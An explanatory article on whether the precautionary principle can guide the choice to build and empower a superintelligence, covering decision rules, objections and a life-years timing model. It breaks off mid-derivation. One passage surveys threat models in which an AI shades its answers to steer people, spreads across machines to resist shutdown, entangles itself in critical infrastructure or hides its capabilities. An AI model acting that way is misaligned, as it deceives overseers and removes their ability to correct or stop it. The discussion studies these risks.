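# The symmetry objection to precaution about superintelligence

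## What the precautionary principle asks, and the choice about superintelligence

The symmetry objection is an argument about how humanity should decide whether to build artificial intelligence far more capable than itself. Many who fear that such a system could end in disaster appeal to precaution, arguing that humanity should hold off while there is a real chance of catastrophe. Objectors reply that holding off may be catastrophic too, so a rule against running grave risks forbids every available option. The dispute draws on older work on environmental and health regulation, where the precautionary principle arose, and newer work on the dangers of advanced AI.

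### Two statements of the principle

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that call for protective measures against a grave possible harm before anyone has proved that the harm will come. It is usually summarized as "better safe than sorry", and much of the case for it is historical. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* recounts that regulators often disregarded early warnings for lack of proof, and that by the time scientists had established, for example, the link between asbestos and lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. Sweden had a version in law by 1969. Under its Environmental Protection Act, authorities had to show only that the risk of a harmful effect was not too remote, not that the effect would occur, according to the OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition*. Scholars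 have since counted at least nineteen definitions of the principle.

Two texts show the range of versions of the precautionary principle. Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which governments adopted, states that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, governments must not treat the absence of "full scientific certainty" as grounds for putting off preventive measures that are cost-effective. The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) contains a statement agreed on by 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically", and puts the burden of proof on the activity's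 proponent rather than the public.

Wingspread is stronger than Rio at nearly every point. It applies to any threat of harm, whereas Rio applies only to serious or irreversible damage, and unlike Rio it has no proviso about cost. Wingspread also creates a duty to act, whereas Rio only rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for not acting. Turner and Hartzell (2004) point out in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that someone who runs a risky activity with no precautions therefore complies fully with the Rio wording, so long as they do not plead scientific uncertainty in their defence.

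Some lawyers read Rio more broadly. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) cite the view of Antônio Cançado Trindade, a judge of the International Court of Justice, that the principle does more than remove a pretext for delay and may oblige states to act. In a 2010 case between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, the Court declined to infer that a precautionary approach reverses the burden of proof. Treaty law does have precedents for reversing it. Under a 1992 convention on the North-East Atlantic, states that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive wastes at sea had to report scientific studies showing that the dumping would create no hazard to human health or marine life.

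Philosophers distinguish weak from strong versions of the principle. Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* describes the weak version as holding that uncertainty does not justify inaction in the face of a serious threat. The strong version requires precaution against any serious and scientifically plausible hazard. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the strong version is paralysing, because precautions can create dangers of their own.

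### Harm, evidence and remedy

Anyone who applies the principle has to settle what the philosopher Neil Manson calls the damage condition (how bad the feared effect must be), the knowledge condition (how good the evidence for it must be) and the remedy (what people must then do). Different answers produce very different rules. Turner and Hartzell start from Manson's analysis.

Wingspread sets no threshold for the damage condition. Large-scale pesticide spraying plainly harms the environment, but it is much less clear whether a gardener using a little weedkiller does. The knowledge condition is even harder to settle. If the slightest indication of danger is enough, the principle covers every risky activity. If regulators insist on solid evidence, they can no longer apply the principle where the science is unsettled, which is the situation it was written for. The German philosopher Hans Jonas,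 an early advocate, proposed giving "greater heed" to the prophecy of doom than to the prophecy of bliss, but did not specify how much greater.

As for remedies, Turner and Hartzell separate four kinds that the phrase "precautionary measure" lumps together:

- abstaining from the activity altogether;
- prevention, which makes the harm less likely;
- mitigation, which makes it smaller;
- amelioration, which repairs the damage afterwards.

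For superintelligence, abstaining would mean not building it. Prevention might mean doing years of safety research first, and mitigation might mean strictly limiting what the system controls. Amelioration, or repairing the harm afterward, would do little about extinction because no one would be left to do it.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

How strict the knowledge condition can be depends on how much anyone knows. Decision theorists distinguish three cases. Under *risk*, the possible outcomes and their probabilities are both known, as they are to a casino. Under *uncertainty*, the outcomes are known, but their probabilities are unknown or known only partly and imprecisely. Under *ignorance*, even the list of outcomes is incomplete. The first manufacturers of chlorofluorocarbons were in that position, because nobody had yet thought that their product could damage the ozone layer.

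Standard decision theory works well for risk, where we can weigh each outcome by its probability and choose the option with the best average. Advocates of the precautionary principle usually offer it for the other two conditions. Druzin and colleagues sort technological dangers similarly, by whether scientists agree that a risk exists, accept that it may exist but cannot say how likely it is, or disagree about whether there is any threat at all. They place human extinction through AI in the last group.

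One way of turning precaution into an exact rule for uncertainty is *maximin*: compare the worst possible outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has an example, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, of a lake that seems to be dying for reasons nobody fully understands. The authorities can add iron acetate to the water or do nothing. Scientists hold three opinions: that the chemical will save the lake, that the lake will recover by itself, and that it will die whatever anyone does. The chemical would also harm land animals that drink the water. If the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5, the choice looks like this:

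| | Chemical saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 |

Someone who follows maximin looks only at the last column and does nothing. The other numbers in the table make no difference, and neither does how likely each opinion is to be true. A rival rule, *minimax regret*, compares each option with the best choice for the same state of the world and picks the option whose largest possible shortfall is smallest. Doing nothing could fall short by 7 (if the chemical would have saved the lake) and adding the chemical by at most 5, so this rule favours adding the chemical. Hansson nevertheless defends maximin as the precautionary rule, because he takes precaution to mean avoiding worst cases.

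Maximin ignores probabilities and all but the worst outcomes, so a modest gain in safety would always outweigh an enormous likely benefit. Few people therefore defend it as a rule for every decision. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, borrowing from John Rawls, limits it to cases where nobody can reliably estimate the probabilities, the people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, the options it rejects have possible outcomes they could not accept, and the threats are realistic. He gives buying insurance as an everyday example.

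### Building a superintelligence and giving it authority

The precautionary principle developed around chemicals, fisheries and crops. To apply it to superintelligence, we have to know which activity we are judging, and people often treat two separate decisions as one.

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In a lecture, the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) pointed out that breadth matters in Bostrom's definition because machines have long outdone people in narrow fields, from arithmetic to chess, and nobody regards a calculator as a superintelligence.

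Whether to build a superintelligence is a separate decision from whether to let it act in the world, and with how much freedom. A laboratory could in principle train one, keep it sealed off from every network, and consult it now and then. From here on, "empowering" means both building the system and giving it authority. "Waiting" means postponing or withholding empowerment, whether for a fixed time, until some condition is met, or for good. A laboratory that builds a system but withholds authority from it is therefore still waiting.

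Authority comes in degrees. A reading-group summary, *Superintelligence 15*, lists the names Bostrom's book gives the main ones. An *oracle* only answers questions. A *genie* carries out a broad instruction and then stops until someone gives it another, according to the definition quoted by Productivity Readers' *Superintelligence* (2020). A *sovereign* has a standing mandate to pursue broad aims in the world on its own judgement. The boundaries are not sharp. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, classes oracles as a kind of genie whose only task is to answer safely. The entry adds that people might manage to build a very safe oracle that reliably reports whether a theorem has a proof in set theory, and still not see how to use that ability to save the world.

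People also worry that a system could gain power that nobody decided to give it. Bostrom's example is an oracle that shades its answers to steer its questioners towards a hidden agenda. Druzin and colleagues add that a system might spread itself over many machines so that no single switch turns it off, sit so deep in power grids and financial networks that shutting it down would wreck them, or conceal how capable it is. They distinguish the control problem, whether people can still stop or correct the system, from the alignment problem, whether it does what people intended. Failing at both is the worst case. They think losing control of a well-aligned system is arguably better than keeping control of a badly aligned one, although losing control would leave humanity at the mercy of a machine that happened to be benign.

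### The precautionary argument, and the harms of waiting

With these terms in place, the precautionary argument against empowering a superintelligence runs as follows.

1. Empowering a superintelligence might cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could become.
2. This possibility is credible, although experts disagree about it and nobody can give it a reliable probability.
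3. Nobody could undo such a catastrophe, and conclusive proof of the danger might come only with the catastrophe itself.
4. When an action carries a credible threat of irreversible catastrophe, people should refrain from it until those who propose it have shown that it is acceptably safe.
5. Nobody has shown that empowering a superintelligence is acceptably safe.
6. Therefore humanity should wait.

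Premise 4 is a strong version of the precautionary principle. It takes its burden of proof from Wingspread, sets a very high threshold for damage and prescribes abstention as the remedy. The other premises are claims about the world. Druzin and colleagues defend something close to the first three. For the third, they quote Robert van Lierop, Vanuatu's ambassador to the United Nations, who told climate negotiators in 1991, on behalf of states that rising seas might submerge, that "the proof, we fear, will kill us." Their conclusion is more modest than line 6. They argue that states have a legal duty to regulate AI to reduce the threat, which leaves room for building it under supervision.

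The argument's conclusion depends on which principle is in the fourth place. The Rio wording bars governments from citing scientific doubt as a reason to delay cost-effective safeguards, but it doesn't mention abstaining. With maximin, the argument needs the extra premise that the worst outcome of empowering is worse than the worst outcome of waiting.

That extra premise draws attention to the possible harms of waiting, and critics of precaution name several. People now alive will keep dying of diseases and old age that a superintelligence might have learned to cure. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, lists possible cures for cancer and help against climate change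 among the benefits that restrictions on AI could forfeit, and points to what AI has already done for vaccine development and protein structure prediction. Business groups opposing regulation in California complained that it would discourage innovation. Dangers unrelated to AI, such as pandemics and nuclear war, also persist while the world lacks a superintelligence that might help contain them. Finally, if one country or company holds back alone, a less careful one may build a superintelligence instead.

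Companies and governments already face early forms of this choice. In March 2023 an open letter with prominent signatories from the industry asked for a six-month halt to the development of more powerful AI, but none followed. California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic AI risk in September 2024. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August of that year, requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems, for instance with a stop button. Druzin and colleagues write that by early 2025, strong models from the Chinese firms DeepSeek and Alibaba had intensified the international race. In the February 2026 newsletter *Import AI 445*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, discussed Bostrom's new paper on when superintelligence should arrive. Clark (2026) summarized its advice as being that a pause might make sense at the very end of the process but is risky.

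## The case that precaution gives no guidance when every option is dangerous

The harms of waiting matter to the precautionary argument because its fourth premise covers any action that might end in irreversible catastrophe. Nobody has shown that another fifty years of pandemics, nuclear arsenals and rival laboratories would be acceptably safe. If waiting counts as an action, the premise rules out both waiting and empowering a superintelligence, which is the symmetry objection.

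Critics give three arguments that precaution offers no guidance when every option is dangerous. Sunstein argues that precautions cause the same kinds of harm they prevent. Manson argues that anyone can imagine any option ending in catastrophe. The philosopher Johanna Thoma argues that what precaution recommends depends on how many decisions one judges at once.

### Paralysis

Sunstein, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), attacks a strong version of the principle, which requires regulators to act whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost of acting is high. He allows that the risk must have some scientific plausibility, since otherwise any imagined risk could trigger the rule. His objection goes beyond the complaint that obeying such a rule would bankrupt a country. Bankruptcy is also dangerous, he argues,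 so a rule that guards against every danger should forbid the spending too. He therefore concludes that the principle "leads in no direction at all".

Precautions can do harm in several ways. They may deprive people of a benefit, as when long testing of a new drug protects some patients from a bad medicine but denies others a good one. They may push people towards a dangerous substitute, as when a country that gives up nuclear power burns more coal. They also cost money, and some researchers believe this leads to deaths by making people poorer.

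In Sunstein's arsenic example, a stricter rule creates risks through both a substitute and its cost. American regulators were arguing over whether to cut the permitted level of arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. The stricter limit was estimated to save between 5 and 112 lives a year, and it would cost more than $200 million a year. The strong principle forbids keeping the old limit, because that might kill 112 people a year. But the head of the Environmental Protection Agency feared that the expense would close some local water companies and leave their customers digging private wells, where the water can be worse. Researchers have also estimated that regulation causes one death for every $7.25 million spent or, on another estimate, every $15 million. For this rule, that comes to about 13 to 28 deaths a year, so the principle forbids the new limit too. A compromise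 of 25 parts per billion would carry both risks, so the principle would also forbid that.

Sunstein does not vouch for these figures, and some economists think regulatory spending is unlikely to kill anyone. His argument requires only that such deaths are plausible, because that is enough for the strong principle to apply. A regulator free to weigh the numbers could still decide, adopting the stricter limit if it would save 100 lives and cause 13 deaths, and rejecting it if it would save 5 and cause 28.

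In practice, governments avoid paralysis by choosing which risks to be careful about. Europe has been stricter than the United States about hormones in beef, while the United States has been stricter about mad cow disease in beef and blood donations. Sunstein thinks this selectiveness is unavoidable because no society can be highly precautionary about everything.

The harms that critics attribute to delaying superintelligence resemble Sunstein's examples. Forgone cures are a lost benefit, like the delayed drug, and a machine built by a less careful rival is a dangerous substitute, like the coal plant. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a reply by Alan Randall, who finds two hidden assumptions in Sunstein's argument, one of which is that any risk, however small, triggers the principle. The precautionary argument about superintelligence is triggered only by the risk of irreversible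 catastrophe, and neither arsenic limit risks anything close to that. To show that this version also rules out every option, an objector has to find a comparable harm from waiting. Extinction from another cause would qualify, but a slower economy or a later cancer drug would not. Whether the deaths of everyone now alive from disease and old age would qualify depends on how "catastrophe" is defined.

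### Why the principle seems to give guidance

Sunstein offers a psychological explanation for why so many sensible people think the strong principle tells them what to do, even if it forbids everything. He describes five habits of mind that lead people to overlook the risks on one side.

*Loss aversion* is the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. In experiments, people who had been given a coffee mug valued it far more than people who had not. People therefore give more weight to the dangers a new technology introduces than to the benefits they would miss without it. They also tolerate familiar dangers, such as driving, more readily than new ones of the same size. *Belief in a benevolent nature* leads people to treat what is natural as safe. Yet of the 1,265 cancer deaths that one study attributed to ionizing radiation in England each year, only 25 came from human sources.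 The *availability heuristic* is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. The Three Mile Island accident made Americans wary of nuclear power, while the French, who rely on it heavily and have had no serious accident, worry much less.

*Probability neglect* means focusing on how bad an outcome would be and forgetting how likely it is. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid an experiment that might cost them $20, or one that might give them a painful electric shock. People were much less sensitive to probability when the outcome was frightening. As the chance rose from 1 to 99 per cent, the median answer rose from $1 to $18 for the $20 penalty, but only from $7 to $10 for the shock.

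Sunstein considers *system neglect* the largest of the five. The psychologist Dietrich Dörner had people manage a computer simulation of a region and try to relieve its poverty, disease and hunger. Many, including well-educated professionals, produced calamities. They added cattle and caused overgrazing, or drilled wells and damaged the food supply. The few who succeeded either took small, reversible steps or saw the whole set of effects at once.

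People can quickly change their minds about a precaution when they notice drawbacks they had neglected. Parents in New York demanded that the city remove asbestos from its schools, although a child's risk of cancer from the asbestos was about a third of the risk of being struck by lightning. The parents turned against the work once it had closed the schools for weeks.

Sunstein wrote about chemicals, crops and power stations, but the habits of mind he describes fit some fear of superintelligence quite well. People may fear a hostile machine more than old age because the machine is new and vivid, while old age is familiar and natural. But he also mentions habits that hide new dangers. People are unrealistically optimistic, they neglect the distant future, and they calm themselves by treating risks as tiny. Someone who rushes to build a superintelligence may have all of these habits. Explaining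 why people fear something also doesn't show that they are wrong to fear it. Sunstein thinks probability neglect helps explain why people want strong action on global warming, but he also thinks the facts seem to justify that action.

### Parity

Sunstein's objection needs some evidence on each side, such as the contaminated wells, but Manson's 2002 objection needs no evidence. According to Turner and Hartzell, Manson is criticizing a version of the precautionary principle that he calls the "catastrophe principle". It holds that if an activity could, for all anyone knows, end in catastrophe, that alone is reason enough to impose the remedy.

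He compares it to Pascal's wager, which can be read as advice to take a precaution. Pascal argued that people should believe in God even if they doubt that God exists, because disbelief risks eternal suffering. The standard reply is the many-gods objection. For all anyone knows, there is a god who rewards people for fitting their beliefs to the evidence and punishes those who believe out of prudence. Believing then carries the same infinite risk as not believing, and the wager gives no reason to choose one over the other.

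Manson argues that the same reasoning applies to the remedies. A superintelligence could kill everyone, but trying to ban one could start a nuclear war, and declining to build one could leave people without the only thing able to stop some future plague. If the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to reject an option, it is also enough to reject banning a superintelligence or declining to build one.

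One might repair the rule by applying it only where the remedy will not itself cause a catastrophe. *Final paper for PHIL321*, a student essay on Manson, considers this repair and concludes that the principle remains incoherent. The repaired rule certainly gives no guidance if the bare possibility of catastrophe is enough to disqualify a remedy. Nobody can ever rule out that a remedy might end in disaster, so the rule would no longer forbid everything but would never require anything either.

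A better repair is to ask for more evidence. Some defenders of Pascal reply to the many-gods objection that only religions that people actually hold belong in the wager. An advocate of precaution can likewise consider only dangers for which somebody has described a plausible mechanism, as Gardiner does when he limits maximin to realistic threats. This excludes invented gods and invented plagues, but some rivals remain, because there are several living religions and nuclear war is a real danger. Turner and Hartzell's warning about the knowledge condition also applies here. Nobody has yet built a superintelligence, so a strict enough filter may exclude the danger from empowering one before it excludes the danger from pandemics, which have a long record. The parity objection then becomes a dispute about evidence, and the evidence might favour either side.

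### Scope

In *Time for Caution* (2022), Thoma describes a problem that arises even when only one option is dangerous. In what she calls cases of cumulative risk, no single act is dangerous enough to trigger the precautionary principle, but the whole series of acts is. The principle doesn't specify whether to judge each act or the series.

Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, applies this to AI in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*. Each decision to develop or deploy a slightly more advanced system adds very little to the chance of human extinction. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that the principle calls for caution once the chance of extinction reaches 1 per cent, and that each new generation of systems adds a 0.1 per cent chance. No single generation reaches the threshold, but fifty together carry a risk of about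 4.9 per cent.

Vredenburgh argues that the precautionary principle is likely to require going ahead when each step in AI development is judged separately, since each brings large benefits, for instance in medicine and public services, but that it calls for caution when the same steps are judged as a series. She sees no neutral way to choose between these verdicts. Even a developer who knows that a dangerous threshold is close can argue that it is blurry and that one more system will make no difference. She thinks how far ahead governments look will depend on culture and politics, and she is pessimistic that they will take the long view, given their record on climate change.

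Vredenburgh thinks the problem is most obvious for what the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls accumulative risks. A decisive risk is a sudden catastrophe caused by an agent, or a group acting together, with central control over the means. An accumulative risk builds up as AI systems spread through the economy, politics and the armed forces, and make the connections between them more fragile. Vredenburgh compares it to a financial crisis. Banks may reduce their cash reserves for decades without much trouble, until a shock hits that the weakened system can't absorb. No single loan causes the collapse, so a rule that assessed each loan separately would have approved them all.

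The risk of delay also accumulates. If each further year without a superintelligence carries a one-in-a-thousand chance that some other disaster destroys humanity, one more year of waiting looks harmless, but fifty years carry the same 4.9 per cent risk. Precaution will therefore seem to favour waiting if we judge AI development as a series and delay year by year, and building if we do the reverse. A consistent comparison must at least use the same time horizon for both.

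A laboratory could move from an oracle to a sovereign through many small extensions of power, none of them alarming. The precautionary argument therefore doesn't escape the objection by treating empowerment as one large act with one large risk, though that description would fit a government that handed over power in a day.

Refusing to ignore small risks would close the loophole, but, as *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* points out, any increase in catastrophic risk, however tiny, would then outweigh any benefit. The paper argues that each of two ways of adding an allowance for small risks violates a condition that any good rule for choosing between risky policies should satisfy. It exempts some interpretations of the principle from this proof.

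### The objection in a table

A small decision table shows the paralysis precisely. Suppose there are two options and the world is in one of two conditions. On an invented scale, extinction scores 0, a world much like today's scores 60, and a world that flourishes with the help of a superintelligence scores 100.

| | The system would turn on people, and no other disaster is coming | The system would be safe, and a disaster is coming that only it could prevent | Worst outcome |
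|---|---|---|---|
| Empower | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Wait | 60 | 0 | 0 |

A rule that forbids every option that could lead to catastrophe forbids both options here. Since people must take one of them, nobody can obey the rule. Maximin ranks the two options equally and allows either, so people can obey it, but it does not help them choose.

The tie depends on the two worst outcomes being exactly equal. If the worst outcome of waiting were a terrible pandemic from which the survivors recover, scored 20 instead of 0, maximin would favour waiting, however unlikely it is that the system would turn on anyone. Maximin would also favour waiting if the worst outcome of empowering were a future in which a machine keeps people alive in misery, scored −50 instead of 0. It would favour empowering if the worst outcome of waiting were that a reckless rival builds that machine, while the worst outcome of empowering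 were only extinction. Adding a third column for an asteroid that would kill everybody under either choice would restore the tie, unless one of the rows contained something worse than extinction.

Minimax regret breaks the tie in favour of empowering, which could fall short of the best choice by up to 60, while waiting could fall short by up to 100. That result depends entirely on how much better the flourishing world is than today's. Gardiner's restricted version of maximin does not apply to the table, because it requires an option that guarantees an acceptable minimum and neither option does. It therefore avoids the contradiction but leaves the choice open.

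Sunstein considers whether the precautionary principle might just be maximin under another name, and raises three difficulties. People who mean maximin should say so and defend it against the alternatives. Maximin would also direct money towards the least understood dangers, because assuming the worst inflates them. And uncertainty often becomes measurable risk as people learn more, so it is sometimes better to investigate than to guard against the worst case.

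### Peterson's proof and the replies

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson claimed to show that the precautionary principle is incoherent as a rule for choosing between actions. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the argument and rejects it.

Peterson starts from a condition so weak that, he thinks, every advocate of precaution must accept it. Suppose that two acts could each have a fatal outcome, that the two outcomes are equally bad, and that their likelihood is not negligible. If one act is sufficiently more likely to prove fatal, people should prefer the other. "Fatal" here means only that the outcome falls below some cut-off. He then adds three conditions on rational choice:

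- Dominance: if one act turns out at least as well as another whatever the state of the world, people do not prefer the other.
- Total order: people can rank any two acts, and their preferences do not run in both directions or go round in a circle.
- The Archimedean condition: if a non-fatal outcome becomes likelier relative to a better non-fatal one, some reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.

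Peterson proves that nobody can satisfy all four conditions at once. His framework uses rough judgements such as "very likely" instead of numerical probabilities, but figures that Boyer-Kassem adapts from Steel make the conflict easier to see. Suppose a policy has four equally likely results, worth 10, 5, −5 and −10, and only the last is fatal. A second policy shifts ten percentage points of probability from the best result to the second best, and ten from the fatal result to the −5. Both policies have an average value of zero, and the Archimedean condition is meant to allow exact compensation of this kind, so they may count as equally good. But the second policy lowers the chance of a fatal result from 25 to 15 per cent, and if that difference is large enough to matter, the precautionary condition says people should prefer the second policy.

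Boyer-Kassem accepts the proof's logic but disputes its premises. He first replies that the proof requires a full list of possible outcomes, so it does not cover cases of ignorance, where many advocates think precaution matters most. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Randall similarly objects that Peterson tests the principle under conditions ideal for ordinary risk management, though its advocates designed it for other conditions.

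The second reply concerns *incommensurability*, the idea that no amount of one kind of value can make up for a loss of another kind. Peterson introduced the Archimedean condition for this theorem. It requires an exact trade-off, and earlier decision theory did not include it. Boyer-Kassem argues that people who separate fatal outcomes from the rest do so because they think ordinary gains cannot compensate for them. Peterson himself describes the principle that way, so his condition assumes what the principle's advocates deny. Boyer-Kassem's third reply is that Peterson's weak condition does not fairly represent the principle.

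The second reply seems sound to me as a defence of consistency, but it gives little help with superintelligence. Refusing to trade deaths for ordinary gains settles a choice when only one option involves deaths, whereas here both options might end in extinction. Surprisingly, Peterson's weak condition is more useful. It requires people to choose the act that is less likely to be fatal, which they can do if they know which act that is.

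### Safety measures that raise the stakes

Manson's argument needed only an imaginary catastrophe caused by the remedy. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne's *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* proposes an actual mechanism by which a precaution could make the disaster worse. Its example is a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. Anyone who cares about her should refuse, because the chalk will help her climb higher, and a fall from there might kill her, whereas a fall now would break a few bones.

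Their argument about AI has four premises. First, a serious safety failure will happen at some point, meaning something like an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. Second, the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse one should expect things to be. Third, safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful. Fourth, people should not do what they expect to make things worse. It follows that people should not make AI safer. The three philosophers present this as a puzzle and invite readers who dislike the conclusion to say which premise they reject.

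They consider three lines of resistance:

- Optimists think that safety can improve faster than danger grows. The reply is that every safeguard depends on fallible people at some point, and that near-perfect safety needs precision, whereas random use of great power is enough to do harm.
- Mitigators would soften the fall. The reply is that repairing damage is usually harder than causing it, and that no repair brings back the dead.
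- Holists look beyond the first failure. People might learn from it, or AI might do enough good beforehand to outweigh it. The reply is that the same reasoning applies to each later climb, and that the long-run good is too speculative to bet on.

Cappelen and colleagues concede more on the last point than on the others. If a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and you can save only the village, you clearly should, even though this makes the first attack larger. Minimizing the first disaster is a different aim from minimizing overall harm, and the premise about power and badness holds only when the same choice achieves both.

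The argument depends mostly on the premise that failure is certain. If good safety work has a fair chance of preventing a catastrophe altogether, the chalk may get the climber to the top. The paper also admits in a footnote that the argument stops working if damage has a maximum. Above a certain height every fall is fatal, so chalk no longer makes things worse. If extinction is that maximum, extra safety does no further harm once AI is powerful enough to cause it.

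The argument is aimed at people who keep building AI while adding safeguards. It does not show that it is dangerous to abstain from building, since the climber could have stayed on the ground. Cappelen and colleagues list a ban on certain kinds of AI research among the policies that might follow. The argument does count against a popular kind of waiting, in which laboratories postpone giving AI systems more power until they have done safety research. If that research mostly makes people confident enough to hand over more power, the delay could end in a worse failure.

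A preference for early, small failures also raises a moral problem. Vredenburgh considers a regulator who leaves AI loosely supervised in the hope that a limited accident will build support for a ban. She argues that this regulator would be using the victims as a mere means to protect others. The accident would also have to be bad enough to change minds without being an existential catastrophe, and nobody could arrange that reliably.

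### What the objection leaves open

None of these arguments shows that waiting and empowering are equally bad. Suppose someone assigns a probability to the first column of the table, in which the system would turn on people. At 90 per cent, empowering has an average score of 10 and waiting has 54. At 10 per cent, empowering has 90 and waiting has 6. The two options break even at 62.5 per cent. At all of these probabilities, the options tie under maximin, and a ban on any possible catastrophe forbids both.

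The second hidden assumption Randall identifies is that the risks of acting and of not acting are typically balanced. He denies it, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites historical case studies of regulation in which the risks were unbalanced. Sunstein's attack on the strong principle does not need the assumption, and he does not treat the risks as balanced when discussing particular policies. He accepts that global warming may be far more dangerous than cutting emissions, but says that anyone who argues this way is weighing risks and has already changed the principle. To keep precaution while avoiding paralysis, Sunstein later proposed a narrower principle for irreversible harm, and Steel proposed a consistency test, under which a precaution must not violate the rule that recommends it.

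Under the symmetry objection, the possibility of catastrophe is not enough to justify either building superintelligence or waiting, because both might end in catastrophe. Both options can carry a credible threat of extinction even if one is ten times as likely to cause it.

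## The case that waiting is the deadlier choice

Even if building superintelligence and waiting might both end in catastrophe, one could be worse. In his working paper on timing, Bostrom compares them by the years of life lost. He grants that a superintelligence might kill everyone, but argues that nearly everyone now alive will die within a few decades without one, so people might live longer on average by building it, even at a large risk of dying at once.

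### No safe baseline

Bostrom is replying to calls for a pause or a ban, and in particular to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who urge nations in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to outlaw advanced AI. "One could equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies," he writes. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. Bostrom also expects threats to human survival from sources other than AI to grow as other powerful technologies arrive.

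Bostrom rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because someone who declines to play is unharmed. In his surgery analogy, the patient has advanced heart disease and, without surgery, can expect to live several more months, with a small but slowly rising daily risk of death. Bypass surgery carries a much higher risk of death during the operation, but if it works the patient gains many healthy years. Whether and when to operate depends on how the patient feels about risk, how much they value later years compared with the next few, and whether a better surgeon might soon become available.

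The analogy fits individuals better than humanity, because everyone has a fatal condition but the species can continue as new people replace those who die. Bostrom can set this difference aside because he adopts the *person-affecting view*, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever anyone chooses. He leaves for future work the *impersonal view*, which also counts the lives that would exist only if humanity survives. He also leaves out what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as alien civilizations, the possibility that we live in a simulation, and the moral status of digital minds.

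### Now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching a superintelligence today and never launching one. He uses "launch" to mean empowering the system, which he treats as a single event for simplicity.

He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, rounding the difference between life expectancy at birth worldwide (about 73 years) and the median age (a little over 30). He also assumes that if the launch goes well, medicine will hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07 per cent a year. Someone who faced that risk every year would live about 1,400 more years on average (1 divided by 0.0007).

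If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years and never launching gives 40. Launching is better when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, that is, when x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97 per cent.

The result looks less strange in terms of losses. Each person would lose their remaining 40 years if the launch killed everyone, but would forgo 1,360 extra years if nobody ever launched. Counted this way, human extinction tomorrow is a far smaller loss than a permanent ban, so even a small chance of success outweighs a large chance of death.

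The figure depends heavily on how long people would live after the launch. Bostrom also calculates the highest acceptable risk if people gained only 20 years of life, perhaps because ageing proved untreatable, and he varies how good life would be afterwards.

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |
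| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

These are chances that the launch kills everyone. Bostrom notes that some or all people might survive a misaligned superintelligence, one that does not share human aims. He therefore thinks the highest tolerable probability of misalignment might be above 97 per cent, and plausibly as high as 100 per cent on his assumptions.

### How long to wait

People could also launch later, once researchers have made the system safer. Waiting lets them reduce the *transition risk*, the one-off chance of catastrophe when superintelligence arrives, but it prolongs their exposure to the *state risk*, the danger that accumulates each year the world stays as it is. Binder weighed the two in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021). He was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and he warned that selfish actors who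 valued their own survival should accept even more risk. Bostrom's model covers something close to Binder's selfish case, because the only harm from waiting in it is the deaths of living people.

The model needs four quantities:

- m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40 or 0.025.
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.0007.
- p₀ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
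- r is the rate at which safety research reduces that chance. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.

After t years of waiting, the risk has fallen to p₀e^(−rt), and a given person has a chance of e^(−m₀t) of still being alive. Someone's expected remaining years are the years they can expect to live before the launch, plus 1,400 years multiplied by the chance that they reach the launch and survive it:

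E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) × 1/m₁

To find the best date, set the derivative of E(t) to zero. After cancelling the common factors, this leaves

p₀e^(−rt) = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

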